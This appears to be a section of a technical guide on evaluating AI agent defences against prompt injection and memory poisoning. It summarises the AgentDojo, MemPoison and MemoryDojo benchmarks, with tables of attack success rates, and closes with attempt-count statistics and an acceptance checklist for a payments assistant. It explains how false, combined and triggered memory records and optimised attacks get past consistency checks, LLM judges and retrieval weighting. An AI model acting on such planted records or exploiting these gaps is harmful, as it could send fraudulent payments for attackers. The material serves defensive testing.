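AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) tests injection within one session, so it can test a defence against the Monday hijack. Its tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Each has a simulated environment, tools, and a check on whether the agent completed the user's task.

Each AgentDojo score applies to a particular combination of model, attack and defence, so there is no single current result. The four detectors in Liu's comparison, for example, caught anywhere from almost none to most of the same planted attacks. A vendor who quotes an AgentDojo score should say which model and attack were tested.

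The benchmark doesn't track memory between sessions, so it can't test a defence against the Halden attack. Its standard attacks are also public and fixed, so a developer can tune a defence to them.

### The MemPoison benchmark of July 2026

The benchmark MemPoison, by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), contains 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. It is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name. At the first level, one record explicitly states something false, such as that a company's software service has moved to a new address. At the second, several records are harmless alone but misleading together. At the third, a record has no effect until a particular kind of request arrives, such as one for a month-end report.

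The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three types of memory store. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the agent gave the attacker's answer, and the percentage of tasks it got right with no hostile record:

| Defence | One false record | Records that combine | Record with a trigger | Clean tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
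| Consistency check before storing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| LLM judge before storing | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
| First version of PromptGuard | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 | 93.3 |
| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Combination of defences | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

The consistency check stopped about 89% of otherwise successful attacks that used a single false record, but only 56% of those that used combined records and 64% of those that used triggers, because checking one new record can't show how it will combine with others or which request will activate it. The LLM judge stopped about three quarters of the attacks with both single records and triggers, although by this explanation it should have done worse on triggers. Judging the source at retrieval worked well only against combined records, which need the search to return all their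 parts together.

Gao and colleagues also recorded where each attack stopped. With defences applied when records are written to memory, 38.6% of the combined attacks got into memory but failed because the search didn't return every part. When the search returned every part, 83.6% succeeded. This is another reason not to increase the number of retrieved records without testing again.

The Halden email is closest to the first level, where the consistency check did best. But the clean runs only remove the hostile record, so they don't show whether the check would also reject a genuine change of bank. The cases are fixed and contain only text, so they don't test an attacker who adapts to a defence or hides content in a scanned invoice. The main results don't cover delay or cost. The code and data are public, so a company can run the cases on its own memory system.

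### MemoryDojo

Yang and colleagues joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions. One tool result contains hostile text, usually in the first session, and nothing hostile arrives afterwards. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna when all the tasks in a sequence came from the same field of work. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are task-level behavioural reach:

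| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Acted on once retrieved | Later sessions affected | Later sessions affected, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

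Mem0 and Graphiti look equally safe if tested only against the fixed attack. The separate scores show that Mem0 often failed to store the attack text, while Graphiti stored it but seldom retrieved it. A stronger model then revised the attack, using a description of each memory system and reports of failed attempts. The attack's success rate against Mem0 nearly tripled, because the new text was stored more often and had more effect once stored. The rate against Graphiti barely rose.

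Poisoned text also spread, because agents that acted on it sometimes saved a record of what they had done. Later searches then returned the original and its copies together. Deleting the original after an attack would leave the copies in place.

The researchers also tested runs that began with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. Attacks on Memora succeeded in only 5.3% of later sessions, but 45.2% of runs had at least one later session in which the attack succeeded. The second figure matters more for payments, because one fraudulent transfer is enough to cause a loss. The attack never succeeded against Letta in the later sessions of these runs.

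MemoryDojo tests memory systems without defences. Each run contains only one planted text, so it can't test a vote against several planted records that support each other. The attacks plant instructions that change the agent's behaviour, so testing a planted false account number would need new cases. Yang and colleagues hadn't released the code when they published the results.

### How many attempts are enough

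The limit of about $3/n$ on a classifier's false alarms also applies to attacks. If the assistant resists all $n$ independent attempts, the highest plausible success rate $p$, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a defence blocks all 300 attempts in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attacker's success rate per attempt, $p$, is about 1%. An attacker who makes $m$ independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. With $p = 0.01$ and $m = 100$, that is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, so a defence that blocked every test attack could still be more likely than not to fail against a persistent attacker.

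| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible true rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Getting the last figure below 5% would take about 5,800 attempts. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the highest plausible success rate rises to about 1.6%.

Attempts are often less independent than the count suggests. Suppose the testers write 30 different attacks and reword each ten times. If the results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, Kohli's formula for correlated judges makes the 300 attempts worth only

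$$\frac{300}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 55$$

independent ones, and the highest plausible rate is about 5%. Letta's perfect record in MemoryDojo's later sessions has this problem. It came from 124 runs, which alone would allow a true rate of 2.4%, but they used the same 31 sequences with four different attack goals. If only the 31 sequences count as independent, the limit is about 9%. Repeating an identical attack shows how much the model's answers vary, but it doesn't add a new attack to the sample.

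Published thresholds can also be lenient. Puppala and colleagues label a design fully exposed to an attack only if the attack breaks it in at least 30% of runs, with a minimum of 30 runs. A design that broke in a quarter of its runs would be labelled only partially exposed, which a buyer might mistake for a pass.

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested, and a new type of attack could succeed much more often. Fixed code needs far fewer test attempts because it gives the same result each time. The company can check the payee comparison by reading the code and trying edge cases, such as a new supplier, an account number with spaces, or a database that doesn't respond.

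### Acceptance checklist for the payments assistant

The thresholds here are starting points, and a company should adjust them to its own losses and staff time.

| Accept the assistant if | Measurement |
|---|---|
| No mail reaches an unapproved address in 300 independent hijack attempts by testers who know the defences | Attack success rate under adaptive attack, with a limit of about 1% |
| No payment goes to an account outside the supplier database in 300 independent runs that each start with a planted email | Behavioural reach over five simulated weeks, with a filled memory store |
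| The log names the source email of every false record that the assistant stored or retrieved | Storage and retrieval rates, and the share of those records with a correct source |
| The assistant completes at least 95% as many tasks under attack as on clean mail | Task completion with and without hostile mail |
| Employees see at most one false alarm a working day, and genuine changes of bank go through after the call | False alarms in a month's dry run that includes genuine changes |
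| Nineteen of 20 payments take less than ten extra seconds, and the cost fits the budget | Delay and model calls per payment |
| Each defence improves at least one result while the others are running | The full test with that defence removed |
| The results come from the installed versions of the model, memory system and defences | Version numbers in the test log, and a new test after any change |
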